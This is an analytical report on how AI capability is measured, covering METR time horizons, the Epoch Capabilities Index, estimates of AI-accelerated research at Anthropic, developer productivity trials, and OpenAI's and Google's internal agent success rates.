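So the doubling time is much more certain than the claim that Astra can do a week's work. The evidence that growth has sped up is less clear. The estimated doubling time fell from 4.3 months to 3.6, or about 16%. That is slightly more than errors in the human times would explain in this reanalysis, but METR also changed the tasks, and its January revision of the suite had shortened the doubling time by more than 16%.

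### Work that no program can grade

Kinniment and colleagues titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Measurement is difficult partly because much valuable work has no quick test of success. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

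There is also reason to expect models to be weaker at work that needs judgment, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can provide that signal by checking code or a mathematical answer, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

METR had begun testing judgment before the November update. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has a clear measure of success. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, which can be judged only by what careful people think of them.

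In November METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people at this, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

Accounts of the evaluation designs are harder to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar.

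The first two statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. A researcher might judge a design competent and still have no reason to run it. In that case, the models have improved noticeably within a year but have not yet produced an evaluation that METR wants. The phrase "borderline above the bar" contradicts Faisal's summary, and it deserves more weight because it is METR's own wording.

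Results like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an improvement, but the labels don't show how large it is or how much more is needed. METR could instead define success as "a researcher would use this" and measure a horizon in the usual way. That would take many designs and many hours of its researchers' time, and with no successes so far, the horizon would have no firm lower bound. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

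Designing an evaluation presumably takes a METR researcher a few days, less than the week-long tasks that Astra can complete. If so, models fail at it because of the judgment it needs rather than its length. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

Even within one company's AI research, agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

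### A single score from many benchmarks

If the best models fail at judgment and differ so much between fields, perhaps a better single number would average over more kinds of test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known attempt, uses the same kind of curve as METR:

s = σ(a(C − D))

- *s* is the score that a model should get on a benchmark, between 0 and 1.
- *C* is the model's capability.
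- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time a person takes to do the task in place of *D*. Epoch AI's formula doesn't include human times, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulties and the capabilities together from the models' scores.

This works because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the first, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the first, so its capability is 10 points above A's. B scores 12% on the second, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 20 points above A's, although A and C have no test in common.

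Epoch AI can therefore drop a benchmark once models have mastered it, add a harder one, and still compare models released years apart. It also doesn't need to pay anyone to spend a week on a task. But the scale is arbitrary, since Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. If leaked answers raise one model's score on one test, the other tests will reduce the error, but if companies train for all the popular tests, the whole index will rise.

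The ECI has followed time horizons fairly closely. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR measured. That ratio can be used to convert a yearly rise in the index into a doubling time.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table lists these figures alongside METR's results.

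| Estimate | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 14 (implied) | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 14 | 4.3 months (implied) |
| OpenAI's version | 16.4 | 3.7 months (implied) |
| METR, November 2026 | 17 (implied) | 3.6 months |

The agreement is close, but some of it was inevitable because the five-point rule comes from METR's own models. The comparison also mixes 80% horizons with METR's 50% trend. The match at the bottom of the table is more interesting, because OpenAI's figure didn't use METR's new tasks. The recent pace is about a fifth faster than the earlier one by both measures, which is a small difference given how much the choice of tests can change either trend.

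Naam accepts that the index predicts horizons on METR's tasks, but objects that neither the index nor those horizons reflect work inside AI companies, where agents succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks. If he is right, the two measures can agree with each other and still both represent real work poorly. Both tend to use tasks that a program can grade.

### Does anyone have a time horizon?

A more basic objection is that a time horizon doesn't describe human ability well, so there is little reason to expect it to describe a capable AI. A good engineer who can do a day's work can usually do a month's, by breaking the job into parts, asking colleagues for help, and fixing her mistakes. Her limits depend much more on the field than on the length of the task. She couldn't do even five minutes of a heart surgeon's work, and a short time horizon would be an odd way to describe that inability.

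METR's contractors had a measurable time horizon because people, like models, succeed less often as tasks get longer. Their success rate falls more slowly than that of most models, and pay and patience are a large part of the reason.

On this view, time horizons are useful for today's models because the models lose track of long tasks in a way that competent people don't, and horizons should become less useful as this problem goes away. Very long horizons are already ambiguous. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with no manager to consult. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone.

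The usual reply is that scores on most benchmarks reflect one common factor. Models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming and science questions, so a measure based on any of these will rank models in much the same order. Astra, for example, improved on GPT-5.5 in nearly all of the 37 benchmarks, from chess puzzles to school exams. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian also found that a single ability score for each model nearly reproduced METR's horizons.

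General ability, as a common factor, would explain the pattern in METR's comparison of fields. If it drives progress in every field but some fields are harder for models, time horizons will double at a similar rate in each field and stay a fixed number of doublings apart. Computer use seemed to fit this pattern in 2025, but driving didn't. However, Tesla's driving software is a different kind of system from a language model, with its own training and hardware.

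The reply works for ranking models and for estimating how fast they improve. It doesn't answer the point about human ability, because a factor common to today's benchmarks reflects what those benchmarks contain, and nearly all of them have checkable answers. If judgment improves more slowly than mathematics, the common factor won't show the difference until there are enough tests of judgment.

### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

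METR used an index of this kind to assess whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, which it could hardly have done with its own time horizons. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews, and METR published its report on 5 November.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

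A measurement of this kind compares two slopes, so it needs many models and fairly small errors. METR's older suite could no longer meet those requirements. By Naam's rule, its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned about 19 ECI points, more than a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. An index can also include any model that has been tested on the benchmarks, even an unreleased one.

Three unreleased models affected the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that with only the public models, one could still claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,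 in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.

This may also be why Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace while the public trends sped up by only about a fifth, since the public charts leave out the unreleased models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its competitors, which would steepen its own trend line without raising the industry's best score. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the 1.9 figure applies only to Anthropic, not to AI as a whole.

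The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, isn't responsible. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

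Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Readers can't easily choose between the two because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told critics that publishing the causes would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster.

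Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. These polls recorded opinions, whereas an index measures what the company produced. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company to the same extent.

But a ratio of two slopes assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress in 2024 as in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian found that hours on METR's chart don't have this property, and index points may not either. According to Infobae, METR warns that the AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for this, METR put the true acceleration at about 2, and possibly from 1.3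 to 3.

That range matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that it hadn't reached this point. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it now has, though METR's range extends well above and below the threshold.

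## Experiments on whether longer horizons mean more useful work

The economic argument for time horizons assumes that agents are cheap as well as capable. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks as long as their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this ratio hasn't risen as the models have improved. If so, a model whose horizon grows from one hour to ten can replace ten times as much paid labour per task at about the same discount. Ord points out that the trend could mislead if costs grew faster than horizons, because some of the progress would then come from higher spending on computing power. Redwood's estimate suggests that costs haven't outpaced horizons so far.

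Computing is only part of the cost, however. A model fails about half the tasks at the length of its 50% horizon, and somebody has to find out which half. Suppose a person needs 10 hours for a task, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the agent's work takes *c* hours. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p) × 10

With *p* = 50% and a one-hour check, that comes to six hours, a saving of 40%. With a five-hour check, it comes to 10 hours, so the agent saves nothing. Time horizons measure *p* at each task length but not *c*, which depends on how easy the work is to judge.

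### Why people still write their own emails

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't automated most one-hour tasks when the best models already had horizons of about an hour. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, yet people still write them. Ho accepts that some people underuse AI, but gives three reasons he considers more fundamental.

Ho's first reason is that METR's tasks are nearly all about software. By some measures, only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is a smaller share still. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that uses chess instead of software. It gives the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though it relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time. METR similarly notes that the benchmarks it compared hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common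 highly paid occupations in the US.

The second reason is reliability. Ho thinks that much real work needs a success rate of 95% or more, and horizons are far shorter at that rate. This fits the calculation above, because someone who has to read every email before sending it loses some of the time the agent saved.

Ho's third reason is that real tasks are hard to separate from one another. He went through emails he had received and considered what a model would need to know to answer them. To reply to one about a possible job, it would need to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had said when they last talked. Supplying this information might mean recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

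This reason is the most persuasive of the three because it applies within software too and doesn't go away when horizons get longer. Witkin objected that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, and Ho's inbox shows that untidiness can prevent automation even when a task takes five minutes. Ho doesn't estimate how much each reason matters, and a handful of emails would be too small a sample for that.

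### A trial that developers no longer wanted to join

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Dubach notes in a blog post that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of around an hour, so a horizon of that length didn't guarantee that AI would help people who knew their projects well.

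METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

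For the returning developers, the time with AI fell from 1.19 times the time without it to 0.82 times, equivalent to getting about 45% more done per hour with AI than before. The best horizons rose much more during 2025, from about one hour to nearly five. The 45% is uncertain because both of the later intervals include no effect.

METR doesn't trust the new results, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

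Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, but they don't show how useful, since developers in the first trial had badly misjudged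 their own speed.

### What project maintainers would accept

The success rates behind SWE-bench scores and METR's horizons come mostly from automatic tests, so METR (2026) asked people who maintain software projects to judge whether the same kind of work was good enough. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

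The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The 24-point gap between test results and maintainers' decisions includes this adjustment. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

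Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable changes, because they had only one attempt, whereas a programmer normally gets comments and revises the work. A few rounds of feedback might have fixed many of the rejected changes, though giving it would have taken the maintainers' time.

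A time horizon based on the same tests would have the same problem. If maintainers accepted only half the passing work at every task length, a model would have to pass every test to get 50% of its work accepted. A model with a test-based horizon of several hours might therefore have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard.

The gap between test scores and acceptance may be widening, but METR's data can't establish it. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

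### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from inside a firm comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which becomes part of the program when someone merges it.) The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so conditions were unusually favourable for AI to raise output. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

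Developers active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer began using the tools, and the rest built up with continued use.

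The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Two stricter methods compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started using AI. They give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. That is plausible, but developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true figure could be well below 1.46.

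People don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The extra work went mostly into newer code, with output rising by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't fall sharply. He and colleagues note that none of their checks measures the value of the extra code.

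Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, or $37 for each pull request beyond the old average number. These amounts are small compared with a programmer's wages, which fits Redwood's estimate, but they exclude the cost of reviewing.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, the best published horizons doubled three times, from about an hour and a half to about 12 hours. Output per developer doubled only once, and AI probably caused less than half of that increase. The study cannot show that better models were responsible, because people were also using the tools more. The researchers tried to measure a jump after each major model release, then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

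### From lines of code to released programs

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. The table shows developers' average output after they had adopted all three kinds of tools in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

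| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also omits programs that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

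Their explanation for the falling multiples is that each stage combines AI's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists describe such a combination with a formula like this one, shown here with equal weights for simplicity:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *Y* is the output of the stage.
- *X* is the work that arrives from the stage before, such as code written with AI.
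- *H* is human effort, such as reviewing.
- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when *X* and *H* are poor substitutes.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1 and *H* stays there, doubling *X* raises output by 21%. Multiplying *X* by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that any increase in *X* can achieve with these weights. Beyond that point, writing code faster adds almost nothing to output until people review faster or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

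Longer horizons could save human effort that faster coding can't. An agent that can carry a project from the first request to a tested release replaces human work at several stages, whereas one that writes functions on request only adds to the code waiting for review. But METR's tasks end when a program grades the result, so success on a long task doesn't show that an agent can handle the later stages of a project.

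Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, even allowing for the parts of research that aren't coding. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise, line for line, as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His assumption about the code needs independent evidence, because lines of code rose far more than anything else in Demirer's data.

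### How much improvement money can buy

By mid-2026, METR had a trial it couldn't trust, counts of code that were hard to interpret, and workers' own estimates of their productivity gains, which ranged from about twofold to fourfold. METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural unit than time for comparing the resources that agents and people use. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better with small budgets and people with large ones, so above this horizon it is usually cheaper to pay a person.

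METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and shortened training by a total of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates for all the improvements, adjusted upwards to match the interviews, gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

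METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation in the timings, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, the longest being that of Claude Opus 4.8. A person spending $3,300 would be expected to achieve a speed-up of 3,300/2,500, or about 1.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the same speed-up for that amount.

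Beyond that budget, human labour gives more improvement for the money. Opus 4.8 had achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% by the end of its run, which would cost about $3,750 in human labour, while $10,000 of human labour should buy about 4%. Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily help, because it might find the same easy improvements. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches.

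The result is very sensitive to the estimated price of human work, as METR shows by trying two other prices.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimate of the human time required changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR considers its estimate highly uncertain, and the interviewed contestants hadn't counted the time that went into the research papers that inspired some of their ideas.

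The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up came from changes worth merging. Some of the rest came from stopping as soon as the model reached the target, which the maintainer considered too brittle. The acceptable changes gave a speed-up of about 0.9%. A person could achieve that for about $2,250, so the horizon could be at most that amount.

At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. This figure resembles a time horizon, except that what the agent spends counts against it, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR's ordinary time horizons set no definite budget and measure only whether the agent passes, whereas the speedrun counts improvements of even a fraction of a second. The expenditure horizon is therefore more useful to an employer choosing between an agent and a person, though it shows only which of them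 can provide a 1% speed-up for less money and doesn't measure how much that speed-up is worth.

METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest, so agents working alone had contributed little by comparison. An agent working with a person might achieve more, but METR didn't test this. The expenditure horizon would no longer exist if agents became cheaper than people at every budget, because the two curves would never cross.

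### Are more hours worth more?

This leaves open whether tasks that take people longer are more valuable. If longer jobs paid more and were harder for models, success rates on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs should fall as pay rises. This pattern did not appear, at least for OpenAI's o1, the model METR cites in its comparison of fields.

Price might be a poor guide to hours, for example because some clients pay extra for urgent work. A model could then have a long time horizon and still be no better at the jobs that clients value most. Or price might reflect hours well enough, but hours might not predict how hard these jobs are for a model. A time horizon would then poorly describe its ability at freelance programming. Either explanation weakens the claim about economic value, but we can't tell from this result which is right. The result also comes from one early model, and the lack of a significant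 correlation doesn't prove that there is no correlation.

METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" for SWE-Lancer and recommends reporting either the money a model would have earned or its success rate. If success doesn't depend on price, these two measures are roughly equivalent, because a model that completes 40% of the jobs at every price earns about 40% of the money. An ordinary accuracy score may therefore be as good a guide to economic value on this benchmark as any more elaborate measure.

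The hours a task would take by hand can also overstate its value when AI changes what people choose to build. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. For example, an agent might write a convenient tool that would take an engineer 30 hours by hand. This counts as a 30-hour task, but if the engineer would never have spent more than two hours on the tool, it is worth far less than 30 hours of wages.

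### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares how well time horizons and accuracy scores predict an economic outcome, so the claim that horizons track value better lacks direct support. The studies show that usefulness grows much more slowly than horizons, but horizons could still predict usefulness well, for instance if each doubling of the horizon added the same percentage to output.

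This comparison would be difficult if both measures came from the same tasks because, as Goel's calculation showed, a time horizon is close to an accuracy score on a stretched scale, so the two would rank models in nearly the same order. Researchers could still test whether output rises by a similar amount with each extra hour of horizon or with each extra point of accuracy. They would learn more by comparing METR's horizons with scores on separate benchmarks and checking which better predicts the time saved or the share of work accepted for models not used to fit the relationship.

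The outcome data would need more detail than counts of pull requests. In his METR piece on misreadings of time horizons, Kwa says that converting a horizon into a gain in research speed would require records of how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. The records would have to cover tasks of different lengths and models with different horizons. He suggests using screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

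## OpenAI's and Google's records of AI on their own work

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published data from its own researchers' logs showing how often coding agents succeed at the tasks the researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Google published a similar chart between those two dates. The tasks are real work that somebody wanted done, and the results suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's chart does.

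### How OpenAI scored its researchers' tasks

OpenAI's September post covers January to July 2026 and includes most of the coding agents that people in its research organisation use. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. The times the tasks would take a human are estimates, presumably also made by the classifier, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

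OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks and fails at 40, and the classifier can't judge the other 20. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The September figures also count some successes that needed human help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded at 40% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 20% without help.

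In November, OpenAI reported how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes these as tasks completed without human intervention. That criterion is closer to METR's tests, in which the agent works alone, but it may be too strict, because a researcher stepping in to suggest a quicker method doesn't show that the agent would have failed. OpenAI changed its method between the two posts, so the September and November figures don't form one series.

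Success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and test models. Success rates differed less across broader categories. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure tasks.

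### Time horizons from four success rates

The four success rates in the table are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the 2–4 hour and 4–8 hour groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart.

In October the odds of success were 0.85 to 1 (0.46/0.54) in the shorter group and 0.54 to 1 (0.35/0.65) in the longer one, so each doubling of task length cut the odds by about 37%. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the odds are 1 to 1 at 2.2 hours, the 50% horizon, and 4 to 1 at 16 minutes, the 80% horizon.

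The March figures imply a steeper curve, with the odds halving at each doubling. Alexander Barry found that a common slope for all models predicted METR's data best, so the table also shows results for both months using the average of the two slopes.

| Assumption | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month has its own slope | 50% | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
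| Each month has its own slope | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Both months share a slope | 50% | 37 min | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Both months share a slope | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's, which doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months. The 80% horizon could have grown equally fast or hardly at all. Both 80% estimates are for tasks much shorter than two hours, so they depend on how the curve continues beyond the data in the table.

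October's agents succeeded at 35% of the 4–8 hour tasks, while March's succeeded at only 23% of the 2–4 hour tasks. So regardless of the curve, the length of task that agents could complete about a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months, provided the tasks in each group stayed equally hard.

These horizons are much shorter than METR's. A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is close to METR's first estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which had come out 14 months earlier. METR's November results reportedly give recent models horizons of about a working week, 16 to 18 times as long as the October estimates in the table.

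### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes the comparison at 80% success and finds a larger gap. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, are 41 times as long for Google's models and 33 times as long for OpenAI's.

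Multiplying back gives 41 × 9 minutes, or about 6.2 hours, for Google and 33 × 16 minutes, or 8.8 hours, for OpenAI. METR measured neither of these. They come from the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Under the rule, a model that scores *x* points higher has an 80% horizon of

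4 hours × 2^(x/5)

A model would need to score about 5.7 points more than Mythos Preview to reach 8.8 hours, and about 3.1 points more to reach 6.2 hours. Converting from the index therefore adds about one doubling in OpenAI's case and less in Google's. Most of the gap exists without the conversion, since METR's own estimate of four hours for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, although Mythos Preview is the older model.

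Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. He doesn't mention a similar adjustment for Google, so the difference between the companies may not mean much.

Naam makes an even stronger criticism of the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress. By his calculation, it overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. He notes that its forecasters have since updated it and had warned that horizons on benchmarks and on real work might differ greatly.

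### Whose hours?

METR and OpenAI may not be measuring hours in the same way. Kwa and colleagues count the time a task takes a skilled person who is new to the code, while an OpenAI researcher usually knows the code already. On the five issues from METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

If OpenAI's estimates describe an insider's time and the same ratio applies, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. Google's shrinks to between about 2 and 8. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, and correctly replies that the gaps are larger. But dividing them by ten leaves factors of only 3.3 and 4.1, which METR's trend would cover in six or seven months.

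This explanation depends on whose time the classifier estimated when it judged a task's length. If it estimated how long a newcomer would take, OpenAI's hours are already roughly comparable to METR's, and something else must explain the whole gap. OpenAI could check which it estimated by timing some of its researchers and some outsiders on a sample of the tasks.

Errors in the estimated task lengths would also shorten the measured 80% horizon. Some tasks labelled as 15 minutes would really take hours, and agents would fail many of them. These failures would lower the measured success rate on short tasks and make the curve too flat.

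### Requests that nobody could complete

METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones, but people at work often ask for things that are vague or impossible. A small share of such requests has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

If 15% of requests are hopeless, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With October's slope, agents reach those odds only on tasks one eighth as long. The 50% horizon shrinks much less, by a factor of about 1.7. If 20% of requests are hopeless, there is no 80% horizon, however good the agent is.

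The result is sensitive to Naam's correction. If the hopeless share were 10% rather than 15%, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of about 3 instead of 8, a nearly threefold difference. Naam maintains that the uncertainty doesn't affect his overall conclusions much, and a threefold error would leave most of a 33-fold gap. But combined with a tenfold difference between insiders and newcomers, the error could account for nearly all of the gap.

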